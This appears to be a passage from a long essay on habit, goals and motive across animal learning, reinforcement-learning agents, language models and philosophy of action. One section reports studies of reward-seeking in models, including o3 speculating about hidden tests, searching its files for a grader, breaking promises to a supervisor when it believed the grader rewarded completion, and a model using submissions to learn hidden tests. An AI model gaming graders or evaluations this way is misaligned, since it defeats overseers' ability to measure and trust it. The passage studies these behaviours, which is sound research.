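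Multiplying by a positive number can't make a repellent cue attractive, so the rule must take another form to explain the salt result. One option is to add the effect of bodily state instead, with $W = V + \log \kappa$. If the salt cue has a learned value of −2, its pull is still −2 when $\kappa$ is 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If a salt shortage raises $\kappa$ to 20, the logarithm is about 3 and the pull becomes about +1.

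A fixed ranking can't explain this reversal, because the rats went from avoiding the cue to approaching it with no further training. But they need not have planned, since the cue could have attracted them directly, without any prediction that approaching it would bring salt. They must still have retained something about the *saltiness* of the taste, because a shortage of salt in particular would not reverse a stored number that recorded only "bad". An association between the cue and salt, combined with a bodily response to salt shortage, would be enough to explain the change.

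A cue can push an animal or person towards something they don't currently want. De Wit and colleagues describe experiments in which people could press one key for popcorn and another for chocolate. A picture they had learned to associate with popcorn made them more likely to press the popcorn key, even after the popcorn had lost its value. Without the pictures, the same people adjusted their choices to the change in value. Bodily state can therefore immediately change the influence of some cues but not others, so a theorist must say in advance which cues the formula covers.

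### Model-based behaviour from model-free training

The words "model-free" and "model-based" can describe either how an agent learned or how it now chooses. Jane Wang and colleagues showed how much the two can differ in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which they developed further in 2018. They trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on a modified version of the two-step task. The training algorithm was model-free, so it contained no model of which option led to which screen.

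After training, the network could adapt to a new series of trials by changing its internal activity, without changing its parameters. Its choices looked model-based under the standard analysis. A reward after a rare transition made it favour the *other* first-stage option, like the person in the right-hand column of the table.

The training algorithm had rewarded the network for doing well across many series of trials, and a network does better when it takes the usual transitions into account. So reward can reinforce a way of learning that differs from the training algorithm's. This result and the evidence of planning inside Sokoban networks mean that we can't tell how a trained agent chooses from its training method alone.

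The network could have made these choices without predicting where A and B lead, though. It could have simply learned to choose B after a reward on the blue screen and A after a reward on the green screen. In a variant of the task in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), the transitions could switch, and the agent received an input indicating which arrangement was in force. The two simple rules would then fail half the time, but a longer list with separate rules for each arrangement would still work. That agent, which combined two policies, showed significant signs of both model-based and model-free choice.

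*Been There, Done That* (2018) added a memory for particular past episodes. A cue on the second screen could retrieve an earlier trial from this memory, and the agent learned to use the remembered reward in a model-based way when choosing at the first stage. The same training process also produced model-based and model-free strategies that evaluated this choice using recent trials.

Researchers have also given the two-step task to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found that GPT-3, an early large language model, chose in a model-based way, and *CogBench* (2024) uses the task to score how model-based different language models are. The ambiguity is at least as great here, because the training text may include descriptions of the task and how to do well at it.

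### Devaluing an artificial agent's goal

It is uncertain whether anyone has run a full devaluation test on a recent artificial agent, though some published work comes close. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven language models to write essays, translations and other texts, and varied the promised consequence of success, such as the number of lives saved. Judges who didn't know the promised consequence then compared the texts. The study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. But it did not first train a model to perform an action for an outcome and then devalue that outcome, so it can't show whether an established action had become a habit.

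*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes an experiment that is closer to a devaluation test. A language model would explore a maze containing gold and mould, while the experimenter altered its internal activity after each move to imitate reward or punishment. If the model learned to seek gold, the experimenter could reverse the signals and see whether its behaviour reversed too. This would test whether the signals act as reward. A devaluation test would also require the model to change its route before receiving any new signal along it.

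The test wouldn't work on the original maze-solving mouse, because its trained network cannot detect that the cheese no longer earns reward. A suitable agent needs a memory or an input that carries information about the current value of outcomes.

Suppose such an agent has learned that the left door leads to berries and the right door to nuts. In a separate room without doors, it then finds that berries now reduce its reward. The experimenter returns it to the doors, with both foods out of sight, and records its first choice. If it goes left as often as before, the simplest explanation is habit, provided it registered the change in the berries. If it now goes right, it has applied what it learned about the berries to a choice where that knowledge had never affected its reward.

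The agent's training would need careful control. If it included many foods that lost their value, the agent might learn to avoid the door for whatever had recently reduced its reward, much as Wang and colleagues' network could have followed a rule about screens. But an agent that had never experienced such a change might fail even if it was pursuing the berries as a goal, because it had not learned to use its memory in this way. One solution would be to train it on changes in value in other settings and keep the doors for the test.

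## Whether one general goal replaces many local tendencies

An agent trained on many tasks might develop a separate drive for each kind of situation, or one goal that it pursues everywhere. Shard theory starts from separate drives, treating values as learned influences that become active in particular contexts. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment and accepts much of the theory, argues that an agent capable of general planning will move towards a single goal.

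### Changing course without new rewards

Ruthenis objects that a pure competition among drives can't explain why people sometimes change course after hearing one argument. In such a competition, old drives with a long history of reward would dominate, and a new one would need many rewards before it could win. Brown and Young's maze agents fit this description, since they still valued features of their first goal after training on another. But Ruthenis imagines a person who has always eaten pork and always opposed killing. A convincing proof that pigs are sentient could make this person stop eating pork at once. Someone who becomes a utilitarian may stop donating to the local community, even though any drive connected with utilitarianism is new. A person trapped in a totalitarian state can work out which values the authorities want to see and display only those.

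Ruthenis doesn't think these cases refute shard theory, because a deep trauma or love for a child can still override the new behaviour. The pork case is also weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the person already had a drive against killing, and the proof changed a belief about what that drive applies to. If a drive responds to beliefs, its effect can change as quickly as they do. The totalitarian state is harder for the theory to explain, because the person has to invent behaviour that has never been rewarded. That requires planning, but the person's long-standing wish to stay alive could supply the goal.

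### From drives to explicit goals

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis describes how a planner could gradually take over. His agent starts with a model of the world and many heuristics, which are rules that recommend an action in response to some part of the world. Training then gives it a general-purpose search, which takes a target, such as winning a game of chess, and uses the model to find actions that should reach it.

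Ruthenis argues that the planner would at first get its targets from the agent's heuristics, rather than simply aiming for reward. The heuristics contain knowledge about what works that the agent's world model lacks, so a planner that ignored them would do worse. Training also improves the agent in small steps, and a partial connection between the planner and reward would bring no benefit. Heuristics can also bias the planner's search or override its result. Fear, for example, can keep someone from considering a plan or make them jump back from a threat.

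The agent then starts to work out what its own heuristics are for. It can observe when they become active and imagine other situations to see how it would react. Suppose a woman camping in a forest becomes alert whenever she hears crunching noises at night, without knowing why. She reflects on this and concludes that the reaction protects her from animal ambushes. Once avoiding ambushes is an explicit goal, she can do things the reaction never prompted, such as camping away from a waterfall that would drown out other sounds.

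Ruthenis calls the last stage "value compilation", in which the agent combines several goals into a more general one. In his example, a vain man grew up liking expensive cars and silk pillows. He decides that he really values high status, and he would now happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. If expensive cars stopped conferring status, he would lose interest in them. Unrelated goals, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about the Oxford comma, may never combine, so the agent could end up with a short list of goals.

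The goal an agent ends up with depends on the order of its experiences. Someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but lives where there are few, might conclude that she likes spiders. After moving somewhere with many spiders, she discovers that she is afraid of them and decides that she likes them from a distance. If she had experienced all three reactions together, she might have decided that spiders were interesting but too frightening to like. The final goal also would not be reward itself, because the agent builds it from heuristics that only roughly tracked reward.

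### Whether the drives lose control

In his comments on the proposal, Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, doubted that heuristics would lose control to the planner. He thought the planner probably developed because heuristics were already using planning to get results, in which case it could remain their tool. A drive such as "make people happy" could also carry over to new situations without merging with other drives.

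Ruthenis argues that an agent with many separate goals would work against itself, because different goals would direct its planning at different moments. Turner replies that consistent choice doesn't require a single goal that the agent maximises everywhere. An agent could consistently trade off ice cream against diamonds when it has to choose between them, and think little about either the rest of the time.

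Ruthenis describes someone who dislikes spiders and is deciding whether to bet that he can sleep in a haunted house. If he never pictures the inside of the house, his dislike isn't triggered, and he takes the bet. If he has "avoid spiders" as an explicit goal, he knows to check the plan for spiders first, and he turns the bet down. Another reader objected that the check only tells him there will be spiders, and that something must still make him reject the plan, which the reader thinks is the same dislike. In this reader's view, there is no separate planner. The agent's tendencies respond to imagined situations much as they do to real ones, and each response becomes the input for the next step of thought.

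Ruthenis answered that people can act on desires they don't currently feel. Someone who feels sick can order a cake for next week because she knows she will want it by then. He takes this to show that some higher-level process acts on predictions about drives before those drives become active.

The cake example is good evidence that people plan for their future desires, but it doesn't show that an explicit goal has replaced those desires, since the cake is worth ordering only because she will want it. The vain man would be a better test. If he concluded that cars no longer brought status and still couldn't bring himself to sell them, the goal he built from his old drive would not have replaced it. Both sides rely on everyday examples like these rather than experiments.

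Ruthenis later argued that a policy that pursued reward directly should do at least as well as one made of fixed heuristics, because it could work out whatever local heuristics it needed. It should do better when tasks are too varied for the fixed heuristics to cover. If so, varied training should favour a general pattern over many local ones. One can work out when that would happen using a simple mathematical model.

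### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, asks when reinforcement learning would produce a reward-seeker, which it loosely defines as a model that habitually reasons about getting reward and acts accordingly. The alternative is a model that learns what works in each task without thinking about reward, an ability the essay calls "local skill".

Suppose that on a given task the model reasons about reward with probability $p$. Its average reward is $s_g$ when it does and $s_l$ when it relies on local skill, so its overall average is

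$$J = p\,s_g + (1-p)\,s_l$$

Let $x$ be the logit that determines $p$. As in any choice between two actions, a small rise in $x$ increases $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. Each increase in $p$ replaces attempts worth $s_l$ with attempts worth $s_g$, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = p(1-p)(s_g - s_l)$$

If $p$ is close to zero, the slope is also close to zero, so even a very effective pattern spreads slowly when the model rarely uses it.

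The two skills also improve with training. If each skill lies between 0 and 1 and has its own logit, the slopes for those logits are

$$p\,s_g(1-s_g) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-p)\,s_l(1-s_l)$$

The factors $p$ and $1-p$ appear because the model can get better at a way of working only from attempts that use it. The essay also multiplies each slope by a "learnability", because one skill may be easier to learn than the other. In the example below, both learnabilities are 1.

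Suppose the model reasons about reward in 5% of attempts and earns 0.6 when it does, compared with 0.3 when it doesn't. Each round of training adds each slope to its logit. The first round adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.3 ≈ 0.014 to the logit for reasoning about reward and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.012 to the logit for skill at it. But it adds 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.20 to the logit for local skill, about 14 times as much as to the logit for reasoning about reward.

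After six rounds, the local skill has risen to 0.62 and has just overtaken the general skill. The model now reasons about reward in 5.3% of attempts, and that share falls from this point on. Reasoning about reward was twice as effective at the start, but the local skill caught up before that reasoning could spread. If the local skill had been harder to learn, or the general skill easier, reasoning about reward could have become dominant on this one task.

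### Twenty tasks instead of one

Suppose that training mixes twenty tasks like this one, and that practice at reasoning about reward in one task helps fully in all the others, while local skills don't transfer at all. Each round then adds twenty times as much as before to the logits for reasoning about reward and for skill at it. In the first round, these logits rise by 0.285 and 0.24, respectively, while the logit for local skill still rises by only 0.20.

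| | Attempts that reason about reward | Skill when reasoning about reward | Local skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| One task, six rounds | 5.3% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Twenty tasks, six rounds | 92% | 0.97 | 0.56 |

The general pattern now clearly dominates. Local skill also ends up slightly lower than with one task, because the model practices it less as reasoning about reward becomes more common.

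Variety produces this reversal only because the general pattern transfers better than local skills do. If local skills transferred just as well, all three slopes would be twenty times as large, and training would follow roughly the same course as with one task, only faster.

A greater variety of tasks can also make up for a low starting probability $p$. The slope for reasoning about reward is nearly proportional to $p$ when $p$ is small, so halving $p$ roughly halves the slope, and it takes about twice as many tasks to compensate. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in its simulations, where plotting the number of tasks needed against the starting probability on logarithmic scales gives points close to a straight line. The pattern also appeared when tasks varied in their starting skills and in how similar they were, as long as reasoning about reward helped on average and transferred at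 least as well as local skills.

### Assumptions and objections

The essay's author describes several of the assumptions as unrealistic. The setup assumes that every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, with nothing in between, and that perfect performance is possible either way. It also assumes that the model trains on all the tasks at the same time, although the author found similar results when the tasks became harder over time. Most importantly, it assumes that getting better at a task without reasoning about reward does not improve performance when the model does reason about reward.

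The last assumption is doubtful, because a coding model that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to write the code. The author suggests that letting local skill help the reward-seeker would make reward-seeking easier to reach. One reader concludes the opposite, arguing that if reasoning about reward depends on local skill in every task and also takes extra resources, training might do better to improve the local skill. The toy model doesn't include those extra resources, so it can't settle the question.

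Other comments concern transfer. One reader suggests that drives specific to a context may make the best strategies in that context easier to find, in which case a policy that reasons about reward would learn more slowly than the model assumes. Another points out that arithmetic is useful across many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Nothing in the equations is specific to reward, so $p$ could equally be the probability of checking one's work. The result supports the claim that some general pattern spreads, but applying it to reward-seeking requires showing that reward-seeking has the required advantage and transfers well.

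Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make other motives plausible, such as seeking to influence how the model behaves once it is in use. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which uses a separate model, argues that the strategies a model tries first can have an important effect on what it finally learns.

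Another objection is that the essay conflates planning ahead with trying to change how reward works. An agent could plan carefully to score well under a fixed scoring rule without thinking of tampering with the scorer. The author replies that the essay only distinguishes taking actions that earn reward from thinking about the grading process and optimising for it.

To test the model, the author proposes training small sets of language models while controlling how often each one initially reasons about reward and how much that reasoning helps. Researchers could then measure how well each skill transfers and check whether more varied training makes reward-seeking take over from a lower starting point.

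### Reasoning about reward during o3's training

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published examples of a model reasoning about reward. The model was a version of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities, before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed this up for OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, as when a model speculates about hidden tests.

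Metagaming increased during this training in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on tasks of that kind. In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't explain the increase there. The model also searched more often for a grader in the files it could access. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report increases in more recent training runs, but they don't compare training on more kinds of task with training on fewer, which would test the toy model.

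Safety training reduced metagaming from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in one with an impossible coding task. The large drop may mean that the model learned to behave well for other reasons, or that it stopped writing this reasoning down.

Reasoning about a grader also doesn't show that the grader's judgement determines what the model does. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) tested this by asking for one kind of number, odd or even, and adding a hint that the other kind would earn reward. The model followed the hint more often late in training than early, sometimes even when emphatically told not to. The released o3, which had gone through safety training, followed the hint less often.

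However, a hint in the prompt may look like a test, and the model may respond to what it infers the testers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this by changing the model's beliefs through further training. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Giving the grader and the leaders opposite preferences matters because a model trained only on what the grader liked might infer that everyone else wanted the same.

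Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader therefore affected the late version's behavior much more than the early version's.

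Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training, while its choices between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. But the increase was clear in only two of the four evaluations they studied most closely, and results in the other two were mixed. They treat reward-seeking as varying in degree with the kind of input. A model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. Reward-seeking would then be a widely applicable drive whose strength depends on the situation, and local tendencies could remain alongside it.

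Højmark and colleagues also point to a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

None of these studies establishes why a model pursues reward. It might treat a high score as an end in itself, or want one because a low score could lead developers to change its other goals. Both motives would lead to the same behaviour as long as the model believes that a grader is judging it and that the result matters. If the model expected that a low score would no longer affect its other goals, it would have reason to seek a high score only if it wanted one for its own sake.

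## Inclination and motive in the philosophy of action

People often have several reasons for doing something, and sometimes do it for only one of them. Vogelmann (2021), in *Willing and Wanting*, gives the example of Mary, who learns that a soup kitchen needs volunteers. She cares about people in need. She also wants a university place and knows that volunteering would improve her chances. She volunteers, but only in order to help.

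Vogelmann defines a person's incentives as the facts that favour an action, given what she wants. Her motive is the end for which she in fact acts. Mary, for example, has two incentives but one motive. A person has an inclination when she is drawn towards an action before she has decided whether to do it.

### Why Mary's case is a problem

Critics call a common picture of motivation the "hydraulic model", and Vogelmann breaks it into three claims. A desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, pushes a person towards an action. Desires that favour the same action combine their force. The person does whatever she is most strongly moved to do, which is roughly the law of desire.

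It is also plausible that if a desire for something helped to move a person, her action was aimed at that thing. Someone who returns a lost dog partly because she wants the reward is acting partly for the reward. Mary's wish for a university place favours volunteering, so according to the hydraulic model it helps to move her. By this principle, she then volunteers partly for the place, which contradicts the description of the case.

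Vogelmann answers the possible objection that Mary must have both motives by arguing that we routinely assume otherwise. For example, a woman may love her rich partner and also value financial security. He can reasonably hope that she stays with him only out of love, without hoping that she stops caring about money or forgets that he has it.

This shows that we think a person can act from a single motive, not that anyone does. People who say they didn't do something for the money are often wrong. Donald Davidson, who explained actions by desires and beliefs, described someone who wants to save Charles pain and also wants him out of the way, and who may be mistaken about which motive he acted on. But he can only be mistaken if there is a fact about which one it was.

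### Three ways to keep the model

A defender of the model could say that Mary did want a university place, but that this desire played no part in causing her action. On one reading, Davidson himself takes this view, identifying the motive with the desire that caused the action. Critics ask why the other desire had no effect when nothing opposed it.

Vogelmann adds a further difficulty. Suppose Mary's concern for others has a strength of 5 and her wish for a place has a strength of 3. Volleyball practice, which she wants to attend with a strength of 6, then moves to the same hour as volunteering. If only her concern is active, she goes to volleyball, even though her desires for volunteering add up to 8. If she thinks it over and volunteers, her wish for a place has become active just because she had to give something up. Vogelmann finds this odd, though it may be less odd than he thinks, since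 having to give something up often makes people count the benefits. But the defender still has to explain why the wish was inactive before.

The defender could instead say that both desires push Mary, and that her motive is whichever desire would have been enough by itself. But which desire would have been enough depends on what else she wants to do. In each row below she volunteers, because 8 exceeds the pull of volleyball.

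| Wish to play volleyball | Is concern for others (5) enough alone? | Is the university place (3) enough alone? | Motive by this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Both |
| 4 | Yes | No | Concern only |
| 6 | No | No | Both |

Mary's reasons for volunteering stay the same, yet under the test her motive becomes purely kind when she likes volleyball a little more, and mixed again when she likes it more still. Vogelmann concludes that the test measures the wrong thing. It may still be useful for judging how far others can rely on Mary's kindness when helping requires sacrifice.

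A third answer is that the motive is the strongest desire favouring the action. On this view, if Mary's wish for a place rose from 4.9 to 5.1, her motive would switch from entirely kind to entirely selfish, even though she cared about the people at the soup kitchen as much as before.

### Kant's incorporation thesis

Immanuel Kant held that an incentive can move a free agent only if she takes it up into her maxim, the principle on which she acts. Henry Allison named this the "incorporation thesis". Merritt explains in *Kant and Psychological Monism* that Kant was correcting a misreading of his *Groundwork*. Critics had taken him to mean that people act freely only when they act out of respect for the moral law, and that their desires determine what they do the rest of the time. According to the incorporation thesis, someone who eats cake because she feels like it also acts freely, because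 she treats her inclination as a reason to eat, even if she doesn't put that principle into words.

Vogelmann applies a similar idea to Mary. He says an intention has the form "do this, in these circumstances, in order to achieve that", and the person's will supplies the last part. Mary intends to volunteer in order to relieve suffering. She may want the university place as much as ever, but getting it is not part of her intention.

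This distinguishes an incentive from a motive, but it doesn't explain what determines which incentive Mary takes up. Gilbert Ryle had raised a related problem for theories of the will. If an act of will is voluntary, it seems to require an earlier act of will, and so on without end. If it is involuntary, it is hard to see how the resulting action could be voluntary. Vogelmann replies that he takes the will to be the ability to form an intention by reasoning about whether to do something, and that he isn't trying to explain what makes actions voluntary. A person actively reasons, but her reasoning need not be a further action that she does for a reason, so the regress doesn't start. This still leaves open why Mary's reasoning settled on one consideration when she knew that both favoured volunteering.

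### A fight or a constitution

Christine Korsgaard's essay "Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant" contrasts two pictures of inner conflict. Her example is Leontius in Plato's *Republic*, who passes some corpses near the executioner's field, longs to stare at them and is disgusted with himself for it. In what she calls the combat model, his reason and his appetite fight, and his behaviour is the outcome. Korsgaard objects that this model leaves out Leontius himself, who seems to be only the place where the fight happens.

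Her alternative, the constitution model, compares a person to a city. The city acts when its citizens decide by the procedures in its constitution, so a riot in which one faction beats another is not an act of the city. Similarly, appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to accept it, and the decision counts as the whole person's because the parts are organised this way.

Korsgaard's two models differ over what makes a movement somebody's action, and they need not predict different behaviour. A person's reason could always approve her strongest desire, just as a city council could approve the most popular proposal every time. The law of desire would then describe what she did, but she would still have decided to do it.

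In Plato's story, Leontius gives in and looks at the corpses, cursing his own eyes. If his appetite overpowered his reason, it is unclear how the looking could be his act. Korsgaard answers that a soul, like a city, can have a bad constitution and still act. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* quotes her claim that we make ourselves agents by choosing according to the principles of practical reason, but denies the related assumption that people who reason about what to do must be looking for a justification.

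Jay Wallace objects, much as Korsgaard does, that the hydraulic model leaves no room for a person's deliberation. In *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind*, Altehenger argues that defenders can answer this objection by combining the model with a divided-mind account of self-control like Sripada's.

### Schapiro on being inclined but undecided

In *Feeling Like It* (2021), Tamar Schapiro develops Korsgaard's approach by examining the moment before the decision, which she calls the "moment of drama". Khosravi (2024), in the review *Tamar Schapiro. Feeling Like It*, illustrates this moment with a dieter who spots a chocolate cake. Part of the dieter has already taken a step towards the cake, but the dieter still has to decide whether to eat it.

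Schapiro asks how we are related to our inclinations at such a moment. We are passive towards them, since we don't choose to have them. Yet to be motivated is to move oneself, and so to be active. The puzzle is how someone can be passive towards her own activity. She thinks we avoid this puzzle if we compare the relation to that of a rider to a horse, a ruler to a subject or a thinker to thoughts.

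Russell's (2022) review, *Tamar Schapiro, Feeling Like It*, lists three conditions that Schapiro thinks an account of inclination must meet: inclinations are not voluntary, they play a part in deliberation, and they put uneven pressure on the will, so that going along with an inclination is easier than refusing it.

The brute-force view treats an inclination as something like a gust of wind. This explains why we are passive toward our inclinations, but a gust pushes a person's body whether or not she agrees, whereas a craving for cake makes it easier to *decide* to eat. A gust also gives her nothing to consider in deciding. Russell points out that nobody really holds the brute-force view, so refuting it does little to support Schapiro's own view.

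The serious rival is the practical-thinking view, which treats an inclination as a kind of reasoning or evaluation. In T. M. Scanlon's version, to want something is to have one's attention keep returning to considerations that seem to favour it. A thirsty hiker, for example, keeps seeing her dry throat as a reason to drink. Schapiro thinks the hiker's thought is simply "Drink!", with no reason attached. She also gives the example of someone queuing for a roller coaster who has decided to stay but still feels like running away. If the urge were a judgement about reasons, the person would have to be stubbornly obtuse to keep feeling it, but Schapiro thinks the person is not at fault.

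Her own proposal is that each of us has an "inner animal", an instinctive part that responds to things without considering reasons. When the dieter feels drawn to the cake, this part is already pursuing it. The dieter is passive towards the inclination because the deciding part of the mind did not start it, but the inclination is still the dieter's own activity.

The dieter can then take what Schapiro calls the high road or the low road. On the high road, a person turns the inclination into something she finds worth doing, and so takes it up into a maxim as Kant described. On the low road, she gives in and comes as close as a person can to acting like an animal. Schapiro uses this to explain the uneven pressure. Going along with an inclination is easier because it offers a chance to escape the burden of deciding, though the inclination by itself does not press anyone to decide in its favour.

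### What the inner animal contributes

Russell doubts that this account meets Schapiro's own conditions. In some passages the inner animal supplies only "raw motivational material", a kind of energy that the deciding mind can use. On that reading, an inclination favours no particular action, which brings the account close to the brute-force view. In other passages the animal wants something definite, such as cake or revenge. But Schapiro also allows that someone might turn a murderous thirst for revenge into a heart-rending ballad. Russell argues that it is then unclear how wanting revenge bears on what the person decides to do.

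Schapiro could reply that the desire still shapes the ballad, which might be about the injury. She would then need to explain how an instinct that operates without reasons can limit what counts as taking it up. Allen Wood, whom Merritt cites, similarly asks how an inner animal could make suggestions that a rational agent understands.

Khosravi thinks the inner animal does have reasons. It is drawn to the cake by something it finds desirable, such as the chocolate, so it seems to act for a reason, if sometimes a bad one. Khosravi concludes that Schapiro, who accepts two kinds of motivation, should also accept two kinds of reasons. Khosravi takes her to agree with the practical-thinking view that desires involve seeing something good in their objects, while Russell presents her as rejecting that view. Khosravi's reading makes it easier to see how an inclination can enter deliberation. But it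 also makes the inner animal more like a reasoner, which weakens the case for dividing the mind.

Before reviewing the book in *Tamar Schapiro, Feeling Like It* (2024), Arpaly discussed a case that is awkward for any theory that gives conscious decision such a large role. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Arpaly argued that Huck acts for a good moral reason, because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being, although he thinks he is doing wrong. In Schapiro's terms, Huck seems to take the low road, since he follows his feelings rather than his considered view. Yet it would be strange to say he is sinking towards the level of an animal. The incorporation thesis itself can allow for Huck if a person can adopt a maxim without noticing it.

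### Whether Kant divides the mind

Some critics object that Schapiro's account is not very Kantian. Wilson (2016) argues in *Habitual Desire* that Kant treats inclinations as dispositions, not passing episodes of desire, and does not believe they come directly from a non-rational source. For example, a person with an inclination for chocolate has it even when she isn't thinking about chocolate, and seeing a cake brings it out.

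Merritt goes further and denies that Kant divides the mind into rational and non-rational parts. She starts from his definition of inclination as "habitual desire". An adult who has often satisfied a desire in a certain way has acted on a maxim each time, usually without stating it, and those past commitments have formed her present inclination. Kant compares a passion, which is one kind of inclination, to a river that digs itself deeper into its bed. In Merritt's reading, the water is carried along by the shape of land that earlier water carved.

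This gives Merritt a different explanation of why we feel passive toward our inclinations. An inclination can arise without our choosing it because a habit has produced it, and it can persist after we change our minds because habits of attention take time to change. But Merritt rejects Schapiro's claim that we are not responsible for our inclinations in the way we are for acting on them. If a person's past choices formed an inclination, they are responsible for having it even when they resist it.

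Merritt also argues that the idea of an inner animal can't explain why unwanted inclinations trouble us. Kant describes a man so ambitious for honour that he overlooks his other ends, including love, company and financial security. His inclinations still draw him towards these ends, and Merritt thinks they should make him wonder what sort of person he is. If they came from an inner animal, they would reveal nothing about him unless he endorsed them, so he would have no reason to be troubled by them.

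That argument seems too quick. A dog owner may well be troubled if her dog keeps lunging at children, because she trained it. Schapiro likewise allows that upbringing and experience shape the inner animal's instincts. But this reply supports part of Merritt's position, since it makes people partly responsible for their inclinations.

Merritt's account works best for acquired tastes. Someone queuing for her first roller coaster may feel like running away without having adopted a maxim of running from such things. Merritt could say that this urge isn't habitual and so isn't an inclination in Kant's sense. That might be right about Kant, but it would not explain one of the experiences that led Schapiro to divide the mind.

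### Taking up an inclination as the work of a desire

Followers of David Hume hold that only desires, guided by beliefs, motivate action. They can accept that people choose which inclination to act on, and can explain that choice by another desire.

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, discusses an example from Kieran Setiya. A philosopher might write a book for personal satisfaction, professional ambition or a fragment of immortality, and Setiya thinks it is up to him which of these is his reason. Sinhababu considers the hardest version for a Humean, in which the wish for immortality is strongest but the philosopher writes only for satisfaction. He suggests that the philosopher also has a second-order desire about which of his desires should move him. Acting on the wish for immortality would frustrate this second-order desire, which therefore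 motivates him not to act on that wish. If the second-order desire is strong enough, it blocks the wish, and only the desire for satisfaction moves him.

This fills the gap in the first defence of the hydraulic model by explaining why a desire might be idle. It also predicts that people will often fail to choose their motives, since choosing them requires both self-knowledge and a strong second-order desire.

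Vogelmann objects that if such desires could switch off desires that favour an action, they could also switch off desires that oppose it. Addicts could then silence their cravings, and dieters their wish for dessert, by wanting strongly enough not to act on them. Sinhababu admits that wanting to have a desire does not directly strengthen it. He can answer that a second-order desire only has to stop the craving from producing the action, not weaken the craving, and that it may fail to stop it. But he still has to explain how it can stop one desire from contributing to an action while letting another desire produce that same action.

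David Velleman's version starts from a different question, how a person can add anything of her own to the influence of her desires. She can step back from any ordinary desire and refuse to identify with it, so no ordinary desire can play the agent's role. In 1992 Velleman proposed that a desire to act in accordance with reasons plays that role. She can't step back from this desire in the same way, because asking whether she has a reason to act on it is already a way of acting on it.

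Suppose a dieter wants cake with a strength of 4 and wants to keep to the diet with a strength of 3. The dieter judges that there are better reasons to keep to the diet, and the desire to act in accordance with reasons adds 2 to that side. The diet now wins by 5 to 4. The dieter's judgement has changed the outcome, and the law of desire still holds.

Velleman's idea explains less about Mary. If she thinks that relieving suffering and getting into university are both good reasons to volunteer, the extra desire strengthens her motivation to volunteer without making either reason her only motive. Vogelmann raises this objection, though Velleman was explaining how a person takes part in her own action, not how she settles on a single motive.

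*Possibility of Practical Reason* (Velleman, 1996) discusses the view that only considerations that appeal to a person's existing inclinations can be reasons for her. These inclinations include dispositions to desire as well as present desires. For example, the smell of apple pie can make someone want a slice when she had no desire to eat before. According to Vogelmann, the paper also describes the agent's special desire differently, as an inclination to do what she accepts she will do.

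### What each side must show

Calling a further motive a "desire" does not settle the matter in the Humean's favour. Philosophers often use the word so broadly that anyone who decides to attend a meeting must in some sense want to attend. Vogelmann argues that a desire in this sense is only a disposition to decide in light of certain considerations. He accepts that such desires may cause the exercise of the will. But if we can explain what the desire is only by mentioning the decision it leads to, the Humean has not replaced deciding with something simpler.

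The Humean must therefore describe the further desire without including the choice in the description. To answer Reid's complaint about the strongest motive, the Humean also needs evidence of that desire other than the choice itself.

If taking up an incentive does not depend on the strengths of a person's desires, Kantians must explain why she takes up one incentive rather than another, without making the choice arbitrary. Pointing out that making a decision feels different from being pushed by a desire is not enough, because a Humean can attribute that feeling to second-order desires or the desire to act for reasons. Kantians who divide the mind, as Schapiro does, must also explain how its parts communicate, while those who do not, like Merritt, must explain urges that did not develop from past choices.

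Mary's choice between volunteering and volleyball shows how evidence could bear on part of this disagreement. Suppose a second-order desire has blocked her wish for a university place, leaving concern for others as her only motive for volunteering. That concern has a strength of 5 and her wish to play volleyball a strength of 6, so on Sinhababu's account she will go to practice. If she volunteers instead, and other evidence confirms both the strengths and her single motive, the result counts against his account. The incorporation thesis does not specify which incentive she will take up, so a Kantian could accept either outcome. The thesis therefore needs other support, such as an argument that nothing would count as Mary's own action unless she had taken up an incentive.

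## Language models that know the better action and take another

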